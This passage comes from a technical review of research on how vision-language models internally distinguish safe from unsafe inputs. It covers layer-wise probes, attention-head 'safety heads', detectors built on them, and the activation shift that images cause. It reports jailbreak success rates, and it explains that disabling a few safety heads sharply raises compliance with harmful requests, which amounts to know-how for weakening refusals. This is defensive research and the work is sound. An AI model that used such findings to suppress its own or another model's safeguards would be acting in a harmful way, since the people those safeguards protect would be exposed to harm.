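In both models, the two differences were largest in the early language layers and generally shrank with depth. In Qwen3-VL-4B, $d^{SU-UU}$ was larger than $d^{SU-SS}$ across most layers. This implies that unsafe inputs were closer in angle to each other than safe inputs were, so the unsafe set may simply have been less varied.

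The vision encoders showed no such steady decline. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the differences were uneven, with distinct regions around layers 7–10 and 18–22. In InternVL2.5-4B, $d^{SU-SS}$ weakened toward the later encoder layers, while $d^{SU-UU}$ went from negative to positive. A negative value means that two unsafe inputs differed more, on average, than a safe and an unsafe one. Encoder layers process the image before the language model receives it, so their layer numbers aren't comparable in depth to those of the language model.

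The classes can remain just as easy to separate when the angle shrinks. Suppose each activation has two numbers, where the first varies between examples and the second is the same for all of them.

| | First number, safe | First number, unsafe | Second number | Excess angle | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | −4, −3, −2, 1 | −1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 32.4° | 87.5% |
| Only the second number grows | −4, −3, −2, 1 | −1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 | 4.5° | 87.5% |
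| Late layer | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 | 9.5° | 100% |

The excess angle is the average angle between safe and unsafe examples minus the average angle within a class, which is the same for both classes here. In the early layer, these averages are 94.2° and 61.8°. One safe and one unsafe example are out of order, so any straight line misclassifies at least one of the eight examples.

Raising the second number from 1 to 20 makes all the activations point in nearly the same direction. The angle between (−4, 1) and (4, 1) is 152°, but between (−4, 20) and (4, 20) it is only 23°. This doesn't affect a linear probe, which can give zero weight to a number that is the same for every example. In the late layer, the two misplaced examples have also moved to the correct sides, so accuracy is perfect, yet the excess angle is less than a third of its value in the early layer.

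It is unknown whether this happens in Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL2.5-4B. Karamat and colleagues did not report probe accuracy for the language layers, and the angles they reported could occur whether accuracy rises, falls or stays level.

### Danger that appears only in the image

The studies so far compared inputs that often differ in obvious ways, such as attack prompts and ordinary questions. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, kept the text fixed. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" about 100 safe objects, such as chairs and clothing, and 100 dangerous ones, such as firearms and explosives. They recorded the last-token activations and computed the Fisher discriminant ratio at each layer:

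$$\mathrm{FDR}(l) = (\mu_s^l - \mu_u^l)^\top \left(\Sigma_s^l + \Sigma_u^l + \epsilon I\right)^{-1} (\mu_s^l - \mu_u^l)$$

The ratio compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within the classes. If $\Sigma$ is the average of the two class covariances and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the ratio equals $D^2/2$, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The small term $\epsilon I$ makes the matrix invertible.

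For the plain question, the ratio stayed low across all layers, and adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests did not raise it. The researchers then prompted the model to describe the image in one sentence, including any "safety-critical context", and added this sentence to the question. The ratio rose, and it rose further when they also added the safety instruction. Removing the image but keeping the description lowered the ratio, so the image still contributed to it.

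Park and colleagues attribute the low ratio to weak attention to the dangerous object. Their comparison also shows how much a layer profile can depend on where the harm is stated. One sentence of text changed the profile, even though the model, objects and measure stayed the same.

The ratio stayed low for the plain question even though the safe and dangerous images came from different datasets, and differences in photographic style could have made the groups easier to separate.

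The absolute numbers need some caution, however, because with 100 examples per class, the two covariance matrices cover at most 198 of the 4,096 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions the measured spread is zero, so the formula divides by $\epsilon$ alone. Doubling every activation would quadruple that part of the ratio without making the classes any easier to separate. It is therefore risky to compare layers whose activations differ in size, and safer to compare two versions of the question at the same layer.

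A distinction that depends on the image can still become readable in other models. In the verdict experiments of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, neither the image nor the prompt was unsafe alone. The AUC for the model's own verdict was 0.43 to 0.68 over the first third of the layers. On pairs that differed in the image, it first exceeded 0.9 at layer 40 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and layer 20 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. On pairs that differed in one word of the prompt, it did so at layers 42, 18 and 21, respectively.

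Those experiments differ from the one on LLaVA in the choice of model, in giving the models explicit instructions to judge safety, and in using the readout to predict the models' verdicts instead of the true labels.

### The results by relative depth

The table orders the results by relative depth in the language model, from earliest to latest. Results without an exact layer come last.

| Study | Model | What the labels describe | Token position and measure | Result | Relative depth |
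|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (assumed) | Responses | Last token of response; accuracy of head probes | Average above 90% from layer 6 of 32 | 0.19 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (assumed) | Inputs or responses (unclear) | Last token; t-SNE | Particularly clear at layer 9 of 32 | 0.28 |
| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Model's own verdict | Last token of input; AUC | First above 0.9 at layer 20 of 48 | 0.42 |
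| Wang and colleagues | MiniGPT-v2-7B | Inputs | Last token; t-SNE | Clearest around layer 15 of 32 | 0.47 |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Inputs | Position not specified; three clustering measures | Peak at layer 17 of about 36 | about 0.5 |
| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Model's own verdict | Last token of input; AUC | First above 0.9 at layer 40 of 64 | 0.63 |
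| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | InternVL3-8B | Model's own verdict | Last token of input; AUC | First above 0.9 at layer 18 of 28 | 0.64 |
| Karamat and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL2.5-4B | Inputs | Pooled activations; excess angle | Largest in early layers, then shrinks | Early |
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (text only) | Prompts and responses | Average over tokens; macro F1 of linear probes | Peak of about 79% in middle layers | Middle |
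| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Inputs with identical text | Last token; Fisher ratio | Low at every layer | None |

In the verdict rows, which use the pairs that differ in the image, the AUC passed 0.9 at a relative depth of 0.42 in one model and 0.64 in another, with the same data and measure. Layer 9 in Li and colleagues' plots and layer 17 in LLaVA-OneVision are also about 0.2 apart in relative depth, so a difference between models could account for the whole gap.

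### Why the profiles disagree

Some rows give the layer where a measure first passes a threshold, and others give the layer where it peaks. A probe can pass 90% at layer 6 and still improve until layer 20, so comparing the two kinds of result makes the distinction seem to appear later in studies that report peaks.

The labels also affect how early the distinction can appear. A response probe may need only a few layers to detect the wording of a refusal, whereas a probe at the end of a prompt has to detect danger in the request, or in the request and image combined. This is probably the main reason the response probes in the table find the distinction at the earliest layers.

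Averaging activations over tokens can make a distinction appear at an earlier layer than it does at the last token. The average includes every word, so even at the lowest layers a probe can use the text's vocabulary. The last token of a prompt is often part of a fixed template and the same for every input, so information that distinguishes the inputs can reach it only through attention.

In a VLM, an average over all positions may also mostly reflect the image. In the earlier LLaVA example of 576 visual and 40 text tokens, visual tokens would make up about 94% of the averaged positions. If the models Karamat and colleagues tested had a similar imbalance, and the pooling covered all positions, the large early angles may partly reflect visual differences between the safe and unsafe images.

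The layer at which the distinction appears also depends on how obvious the harm is. Attack prompts and general visual questions differ in topic, format and often length, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Pairs that differ in only one word or one edited image region contain far fewer clues. This fits the late appearance of the distinction in two of the three models, and the low Fisher ratio when the text was identical. So if one study finds the distinction in an early layer and another finds it in a late layer, that is not necessarily evidence of different safety mechanisms.

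The decline after the middle layers may depend on what the model is about to output. The last layers prepare the next word, which need not reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests if the model answers both alike. Wang and colleagues found that unmodified MiniGPT-v2 failed to refuse at least 93% of the prompts in each of their three harmful datasets, which is consistent with the renewed mixing in their plots. If a model's task is instead to output a safety verdict, its last activation determines that verdict, so the information must still be present there.

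This explanation fits LLaVA-OneVision less well. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the unmodified model gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the JailBreakV prompts, so its first words should often have differed between attacks and ordinary questions. Training linear probes on the full activations after layer 17 would help show whether the distinction fades in that model or only becomes harder to detect with clustering measures.

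## Do some attention heads carry more of the distinction than others?

Some attention heads separate malicious from benign prompts better than others, but mainly when the probes have very little training data. With one or two examples, a small group of heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B separates the two with over 80% accuracy, while most heads do not. With a few hundred examples, more than half of the heads exceed 80%.

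Li and colleagues introduced training one probe per head in their 2023 study of truthfulness. They ranked the heads of LLaMA-7B by probe accuracy and steered only the top $K$. Zheng and colleagues applied per-head probing to safety in VLMs.

### From 336 examples to two

Zheng and colleagues used 1,680 unsafe image–text prompts from MM-SafetyBench and 1,680 safe ones that other researchers had generated with GPT-4. In the unsafe prompts, the harmful phrase appears as text inside a generated image, and the accompanying question is usually harmless by itself. For each attention head, they trained a logistic-regression probe on activations at the last prompt token, using 10% of the data (about 336 examples) for training and the other 90% for testing.

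Probes on more than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy. The paper describes malicious and benign inputs as linearly separable in most heads, but this uses the term more loosely than usual, since a probe with 80% accuracy misclassifies one example in five.

Zheng and colleagues then cut the training data in steps, down to 0.1%, which they describe as two training samples. The number of heads above 80% accuracy dropped rapidly, but a small subset stayed above that level. In 20 repetitions with different random samples, these heads had high average accuracy and low variance. The researchers call them "safety heads".

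### Why scarce data separates the heads

A standard logistic regression probe trained on one safe and one unsafe example puts its boundary halfway between the two activations, so it gives a new example the label of whichever is closer. This works only if the gap between the classes is large compared with the variation within them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the activations of each class scatter equally in all 128 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are a distance $D$ apart. A difference-in-means readout trained on $n$ examples per class, with its cut halfway between the two averages, has an accuracy of about

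$$A \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2/2}{\sqrt{D^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right) + 128\left(\frac{2}{n}+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term with 128 is mostly the error in estimating the direction between the classes. It equals 384 for one example per class and only 1.6 for 160.

| Distance between class averages | 1 example per class | 10 per class | 160 per class |
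|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 6 | 80% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The three heads' accuracies are within three points of each other with 160 examples per class, but 27 points apart with one example per class. Real activations scatter unevenly, so the exact numbers would differ, but the pattern should hold because a probe with plenty of data can find even a small difference between the classes. Its accuracy then gets close to the maximum and no longer shows how large that difference is.

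This helps reconcile the safety heads with the VLM study by Li and colleagues, whose response probes showed minimal differences between heads from layer 6 on. Those probes had about 320 training examples and scored close to the maximum. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with one or two training examples, so the heads may have differed in ways the test could not reveal.

But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues' larger training set was almost the same size, yet a substantial share of their heads stayed at or below 80%. The tasks also differed. The response probes distinguished refusals from harmful answers, which often differ in their wording, while the prompt probes had to detect harm that was mostly in the image.

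Harder tasks can expose differences between heads even when data is plentiful. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) probed 15 positions in each layer of an uncensored version of the text model Llama-3.1-8B, using a benchmark of safe and unsafe text. Averaged over all heads, head activations had the lowest accuracy of any position. The best heads scored far above that average, and Song and colleagues chose them as the most promising source of a safety signal.

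Because the attention heads seemed so alike, Li and colleagues chose only what share of a layer's heads to steer. They tested several shares on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Steering 60% of the heads instead of 50% made the model noticeably safer and slightly less accurate on science questions. Going from 70% to 80% reduced accuracy much more and added little safety, so they settled on 70%, or about 22 of the 32 heads. They varied only the number of heads, and would have had to compare different sets of 22 to find out whether it matters which heads are steered.

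### How the selection works

Zheng and colleagues turned the few-example test into a selection procedure:

1. Draw one safe and one unsafe prompt at random from the training set.
2. Train a probe on each head's activations for this pair.
3. Measure each probe's accuracy on a separate validation set.
4. Repeat with new random pairs, 20 times in all, and average the results.
5. Take the $k$ heads with the highest accuracy. If their mean accuracy exceeds a preset threshold, stop and keep them.
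6. Otherwise, add another pair to the training sample and start again.

The procedure therefore stops at the smallest amount of data that gives good probes. For most datasets, one or two pairs were enough to find heads with accuracy above 80%.

Any method that picks the best of 1,024 probes will also pick up some luck. Suppose every probe is useless, the probes are independent, and a researcher scores each one on 100 examples. Each score then has an average of 50% and a standard error of

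$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The best of the 1,024 scores has an even chance of being below $z$ standard errors above average when

$$\Phi(z)^{1024} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad z \approx 3.2$$

Even if every probe were useless, the best one should therefore reach about 66% accuracy (50% + 3.2 × 5%). If a paper reported only that its best head reached 66% on 100 examples, that would not be evidence that the head separates safe from unsafe responses.

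This kind of luck doesn't explain the safety heads. Zheng and colleagues validated on 90% of the data, about 3,000 examples, which lowers the standard error to 0.9 points and the expected score of the best useless probe to 53%. They used a smaller pool of 232 pairs to build their detector, but even there the best useless probe should reach only about 57%. Real heads also share much of their input, so their scores are correlated, which tends to lower the best score expected by chance even further.

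The 20 repetitions protect against a lucky training pair, which a large validation set does not. If a head did well only because of one unusually typical pair, its scores would vary widely from run to run, but the selected heads had low variance. In the truthfulness study, the best head also scored far above what chance would explain. With about 1,180 validation examples, the best useless probe should have scored about 55%, while the best head scored 83.3%.

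The calculation rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the heads specialise in safety. The procedure rewards any large and consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences between their sources. It also resembles a method for ordinary image classification. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) ranks heads by few-shot accuracy, assigning each example to the class with the nearest average activation:

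$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\min_{c}\, \lVert a_l^h(x) - \mu_c^{l,h} \rVert$$

Here $\mu_c^{l,h}$ is the average activation of class $c$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The researchers found that a sparse subset of heads was enough for vision-language tasks in general. Some "safety heads" may therefore just summarise the whole input well. One could test this directly by checking whether the same heads also rank highly for distinctions unrelated to safety, such as indoor versus outdoor photos.

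*LVLM-FDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects heads by "separation probability" instead of few-example accuracy. Separation probability is a lower bound on how accurately a classifier would separate malicious from benign examples it has not seen.

### A detector built from the chosen heads

Zheng and colleagues joined the selected heads' activations into one vector and trained a single logistic regression on it. With 16 heads, the vector has 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. The detector reads it while the model computes the first word of its answer, before the user sees any output.

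If the detector classifies a prompt as malicious, the software adds a warning that tells the model to refuse with a fixed sentence, rather than blocking the request directly, and the model restarts its answer. If the detector classifies the prompt as benign, the software adds a note that the input is safe and asks for a full answer.

The table compares the models with and without the detector. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of malicious prompts that did not lead to a refusal, and the pass rate is the share of benign prompts that the model answered.

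| Test set | Model | ASR, unmodified | ASR, with detector | Pass rate, unmodified | Pass rate, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.21% | 3.57% | 94.94% | 90.03% |
| MM-SafetyBench | MiniGPT4-7B | 77.74% | 4.77% | 93.39% | 91.62% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85% | 3.46% | 97.14% | 96.49% |
| VLGuard | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.87% | 2.55% | 97.85% | 98.92% |
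| VLGuard | MiniGPT4-7B | 46.42% | 1.72% | 99.11% | 99.28% |
| VLGuard | Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.81% | 1.24% | 97.85% | 97.75% |

The pass rates matter because a system can reach a low ASR by refusing almost everything. AdaShield, a defence that adds a protective prompt, lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's ASR on MM-SafetyBench to 3.89%, but it also lowered the model's pass rate to 36.73%.

The ASR here is based on keywords. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "It's important to note", so a harmful answer with a standard disclaimer could count as safe. This probably has little effect on the results with the detector, because the warning specifies a refusal that contains the keywords. The ASR then mostly measures how many malicious prompts the detector missed.

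Replacing the detector's logistic regression with a small neural network raised LLaVA's ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 3.57% to 4.53%, so a linear boundary was sufficient. Averaging activations over all prompt tokens, instead of using only the last token, lowered accuracy from 95.38% to 67.11%. A separate classifier using the selected heads sorted prompts into 13 types of harm and a benign class with 79.9% accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about a prompt's topic as well as whether it is harmful.

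Transfer to new data is a more demanding test. Zheng and colleagues selected heads and trained a detector on MM-SafetyBench, then applied both to VLGuard without retraining. Accuracy was 88.6%, about ten points below a detector trained on VLGuard itself. VLGuard contains harmful text as well as harmful images, so the detector had learned more than the image format of MM-SafetyBench. Detectors built from randomly chosen heads transferred much worse, which is further evidence that the selected heads did not perform well by chance.

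Transfer to VLGuard was best with about 16 to 40 heads and declined beyond that, while accuracy on MM-SafetyBench kept rising. This suggests that the extra activations gave the detector more features specific to MM-SafetyBench, which were useless or misleading on VLGuard. Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to noise from the additional heads, but this is less likely because pure noise should not have improved accuracy on MM-SafetyBench.

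One head may be enough for some datasets. *One Head to Rule Them All* describes a single-head detector that stopped more than 98% of unsafe inputs in several VLMs and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of safe ones. In its code, AIASLab's *Oh Defense*, the example commands for LLaVA-1.5-7B use head [8,2], presumably head 2 of layer 8. They set the detection threshold using unsafe prompts from VLSafe and safe ones from LLaVA-Instruct. The harmful requests in VLSafe are explicit in the text, so they are easier to distinguish from safe prompts than requests whose harm depends on the image.

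### What happens when researchers remove the heads

A probe can find information in an attention head even if the model never uses that information. To test whether safety heads affect the answer, Zheng and colleagues scaled the heads' activations to almost zero and let the model respond. Their description of the main experiment is inconsistent about whether the share of refusals rose or fell. A later experiment gives usable numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImgJP, a set of images with small changes chosen to make a model comply with harmful requests.

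| | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on ImgJP | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| Score on MM-Vet | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

Removing 16 or 32 heads raised the ASR by only about five points, but removing 64 raised it by 28. The score on MM-Vet, which tests general visual skills, hardly changed, so the higher ASR at 64 heads is unlikely to come from a general loss of ability.

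It is harder to tell whether the choice of heads mattered. When the researchers removed 32 random heads in the main experiment, the MM-Vet score dropped substantially and the model began to give irrelevant answers. Refusals are hard to measure in such a model, because a keyword test counts meaningless text as a successful attack. A better control would remove random heads without damaging the model's general skills.

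In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ranked heads in text-only models by the effect of disabling them, without using probes. They made a head spread its attention evenly over its own position and all earlier ones, rather than deleting its output, so that it could no longer pick out particular words. Doing this to the single most important head of Llama-2-7B-chat raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

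Wang and colleagues extended the method to VLMs. They collected 100 harmful prompts that the model refused and recorded its final-layer activations. They then disabled one head at a time and measured how much the main pattern in those activations changed:

$$R(h) = \arccos\left|\,u \cdot u_{\setminus h}\right|$$

Here $u$ is the first left singular vector of the activations, a unit vector that summarises their strongest pattern, and $u_{\setminus h}$ is the same vector computed with head $h$ disabled. In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, this vector has one number per prompt. The score therefore measures changes in how the prompts relate to each other, and may not reflect a change that affects all of them equally.

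Some heads matter for every input, harmful or not. To exclude them, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 ordinary visual questions and removed any head that was near the top of both lists. The ten highest-scoring heads that remained were concentrated in the earlier layers.

Disabling the top five heads raised the attack success rate on previously refused prompts by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 in MiniGPT-v2. The average increase was 47 points, so if that average covers all three models in the study, the increase in Qwen-VL-7B was only about 15. Refused prompts were unusual, because the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2 refused only about 2% and 1% of MM-SafetyBench prompts in the study's main test. The five heads matter for the few requests these models refuse, but their importance for other requests is unclear.

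These heads may not always be in early layers. *ASGuard* (2025) reran Zhou and colleagues' algorithm on text models and found important heads in both early and late layers.

Ranking heads by probe accuracy can select different heads than ranking them by the effect of removing them. A head's activations may clearly indicate harm even if later layers don't use that information, and a probe may perform poorly on a head that is essential for refusing. In text-only models, Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that the heads whose activations still indicate harm during a successful attack differ from those whose suppression makes the model comply. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) likewise distinguishes heads that attend to a harmful word in the prompt from heads that help produce the refusal. Comparing both rankings in the same VLM would show how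 much Zheng and colleagues' safety heads overlap with Wang and colleagues'.

If refusals depend on only a few heads, an attack needs to suppress only those few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats this as a weakness of text models and proposes a training method, attention head-level dropout, that spreads safety behaviour over more heads.

### Do images reduce the number of safety heads?

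Zheng and colleagues suggest that VLMs are more vulnerable than text-only models because they have fewer safety heads. They tested this by counting the safety heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B when given malicious text alone, an image and text, and an image and text after safety training on VLGuard.

In two comparisons, the number of safety heads changed in the same direction as the reject rate, the share of malicious prompts that the model refused. There were fewer safety heads with an image than without one, and the reject rate was 24% lower. Safety training increased the number of heads, and the reject rate rose from 41.92% to 81.28%.

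The first comparison changes the input but not the model. In the text-only condition, the harm has to be in the text of the request, while in the image condition it is mostly in the picture. The head count could fall because harm is harder to detect in an image, even if visual training had not damaged any heads. Running Vicuna and LLaVA on the same text prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

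In the second comparison, the extra safety heads may be a result of the refusals rather than their cause. The probes read the last prompt token, where the model is about to choose its first word. After safety training, that word often begins an apology when the prompt is malicious and an ordinary answer when it is benign. More heads could then separate malicious from benign prompts because they encode the coming refusal, even if the model is no better at recognising harm.

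## Why do probes trained on text fail when an image is added?

Adding an image moves a VLM's activations so far that a boundary learned from text no longer falls between safe and unsafe inputs. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs often still differ, and a probe trained on image–text data can detect the difference. But when the image is harmful and the text is harmless, the difference also gets smaller, and in some experiments it nearly disappears.

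### From text to text, and from text to images

In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network for each attention head to tell safe instructions from unsafe ones. They trained these networks on one set of text instructions, then tested them on a second text set and on a set with images.

| Set | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| TextSet A | 468 from Alpaca, 200 from XSTest | 250 from XSTest, 418 from Refusal |
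| TextSet B | 500 from Alpaca | 500 from SafeBench (text) |
| MultiSet | 500 from VLGuard | 500 from SafeBench (image and text) |

Probes trained on another text dataset kept an accuracy above 80% on TextSet B for about 85% of the attention heads. On MultiSet, which includes images, accuracy fell to chance for nearly all heads. Training the probes on TextSet B instead gave similar results. Li and colleagues conclude that the language model's safety training is not robust when an image changes the activations.

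The make-up of the sets weakens this conclusion. The safe examples in both text sets come mostly or entirely from Alpaca, which makes transfer between them easier. The XSTest counts also can't be right, because XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts. The printed numbers give TextSet A exactly 668 safe and 668 unsafe examples, while swapping the two XSTest counts would give 718 safe and 618 unsafe, so the mistake may be in the labels as well as in the table.

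MultiSet has a more serious problem because it may contain no safe examples. According to the table's caption, its VLGuard items come in equal parts from the Safe-Unsafe and Unsafe subsets, and both subsets contain only requests that a model should refuse. If the caption is correct, a perfect detector of unsafe instructions would flag all 1,000 items and score exactly 50%. The caption may name the wrong subset, but unless it does, the chance-level result can't show that the probes failed.

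### What an accuracy of 50% can hide

Suppose the safe class is valid after all. Accuracy could still fall to 50% for very different reasons. The image might add roughly the same vector $c$ to every activation, which would be a common offset. Or it might erase the distinction, so that safe and unsafe inputs end up with the same range of activations. For a linear probe, an offset has a simple effect:

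$$w \cdot (a + c) + b = (w \cdot a + b) + w \cdot c$$

This is equivalent to changing the probe's constant $b$, which can lower accuracy but leaves the AUC unchanged.

The table shows ten inputs scored by a probe trained on text. A score above zero means "unsafe".

| Condition | Safe scores | Unsafe scores | Accuracy with cut at 0 | AUC | Accuracy with best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −5, −4, −3, −2, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 90% | 0.96 | 90% |
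| Image adds an offset of −7 | −12, −11, −10, −9, −5 | −6, −4, −3, −2, −1 | 50% | 0.96 | 90% |
| Image adds an offset and weakens the distinction | −10, −9, −7, −6, −3 | −8, −5, −4, −2, −1 | 50% | 0.80 | 80% |
| Image erases the distinction | −9, −7, −5, −3, −1 | −9, −7, −5, −3, −1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |

When an image is added, the probe classifies every input as safe in all three cases, so its accuracy is 50% in each, but AUC distinguishes them. If the image only offsets the scores, moving the decision threshold from 0 to −7 restores the original accuracy without retraining the probe.

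Something similar happens in text-only models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests on later versions of the model they were trained on. The AUC stayed about the same, but a decision threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

Li and colleagues reported accuracy rather than AUC for their transfer test. Their probes were also nonlinear, so even adding the same offset to every activation could have changed the order of the scores by moving activations into a region where the probe had no training data. A linear probe gives a cleaner test because such an offset shifts every score equally and leaves their order unchanged.

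### A shift towards the "safe" side

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear probes on the last-token activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They used 160 unsafe instructions from MM-SafetyBench and 160 safe ones from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of ordinary questions about images. Each instruction had three image versions: a picture, the key text rendered as an image, and both combined. To make a text-only version, they replaced the image with a caption written by the VLM.

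In the middle layers, probes trained on text were about 90% accurate on text but only about 60% accurate on image–text inputs. With images added, they classified about 95% of the safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Zou and colleagues call this "safety perception distortion", meaning that the image moves activations towards the side that the probes associate with safe requests.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop an offset can explain. The probes caught 30% of the unsafe inputs and raised false alarms on 5% of the safe ones. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, is

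$$d = \Phi^{-1}(0.95) - \Phi^{-1}(0.70) \approx 1.64 - 0.52 = 1.12$$

which gives

$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.79, \qquad \text{best accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) \approx 0.71$$

On text, 90% accuracy corresponds to a distance of about 2.56 and an AUC of about 0.97. Moving the probe's threshold would raise accuracy on image–text inputs from about 62% to 71%, but not back to 90%, so an offset explains only part of the drop. The rest occurs because the distinction between safe and unsafe responses either became weaker or moved to a direction that the text probe doesn't measure.

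Retraining can tell these two possibilities apart, because a new probe can find a new direction. Zou and colleagues trained new probes on the image–text inputs, which reached only about 65% accuracy. The test set had 64 instructions in three versions each, so the standard error could be as high as 6 points. With an error that large, 65% can't be distinguished from 71%, but a true accuracy of 90% is very unlikely. The distinction itself therefore appears to have weakened on this dataset.

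By contrast, Zheng and colleagues' attention-head detector reached about 95% accuracy on image–text prompts from MM-SafetyBench in the same LLaVA model, which rules out erasure for that dataset. The safe examples probably explain much of the difference. Zou and colleagues rendered both their safe and unsafe questions as text in images, so their probes couldn't use the image format to recognise unsafe inputs.

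### Is it the image itself or what the image shows?

To measure the shift, Zou and colleagues defined a safety direction $s$ as the mean activation for safe text-only inputs minus the mean for unsafe ones. They computed the average change in activations from the captioned version of an input to its image version, and took the cosine between this change and $s$. The cosine was above 0.7 for unsafe requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

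In this comparison, the text-only version of a harmful request is also more explicit, because the caption states in words what the picture shows. To control for this, the researchers added a blank image to the captioned requests and kept the harmful text. The cosine was still positive, so even a blank image can move activations towards the "safe" side.

However, the direction of this effect depends on the model, so the shift can't generally be described as "safer". In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to text requests and measured only the models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose from 12% to 63%. Refusals also rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model run without any added filter. In Pixtral-12B, by contrast, the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer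 rose from 48% to 81%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no significant change on either measure.

### Can one fixed vector undo the shift?

If images add a common offset, subtracting it should bring the distinction back. Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, does something slightly different. It computes a separate shift $m$ for each input and removes the part of it that lies along $s$:

$$m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}, \qquad \hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

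The correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%, while the model's MM-Vet score stayed almost the same. Safe and unsafe image–text inputs also became separable again after the correction.

This doesn't show that the distinction had survived in the original activations. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\hat{x} \cdot s = x_{\text{image}} \cdot s - m \cdot s = x_{\text{caption}} \cdot s$$

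The corrected activation has the same position along the safety direction as the captioned version. ShiftDC would therefore restore the separation even if the image had erased it, because the caption supplies it again.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) ran a stricter test on Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, subtracting the same vector from every input. They computed a refusal direction $d$ from text and asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images. They measured separation as the average cosine between $d$ and the activations for unsafe images, minus the same average for safe images. This difference was small in all three models. In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal, the opposite of the shift in LLaVA.

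The researchers then ran the models on randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted the average activation $\mu$ from every input. The separation rose across layers in all three models. In a plot of Gemma 3's activations, unsafe images now lined up with refused text requests and safe images with accepted ones.

Because $\mu$ is the same for every input, it contains no information about whether a particular image is safe. It also cancels out of the gap between the classes:

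$$(\bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu) \cdot d - (\bar{h}_{\text{safe}} - \mu) \cdot d = (\bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}) \cdot d$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation of a class. The gap along $d$ therefore existed before the subtraction. The component shared by all images made the activations long, and the cosine divides by their length, which hid the gap. This is the clearest evidence for an offset. It also shows that the direction learned from text is still informative for images, although we can't tell from a higher average cosine how many individual images a probe would classify correctly.

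*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured how uniform the shift is at three layers in each of five VLMs. It compared every prompt without an image, with a benign image and with an image from a jailbreak attack. The average shifts for benign and jailbreak images pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99.

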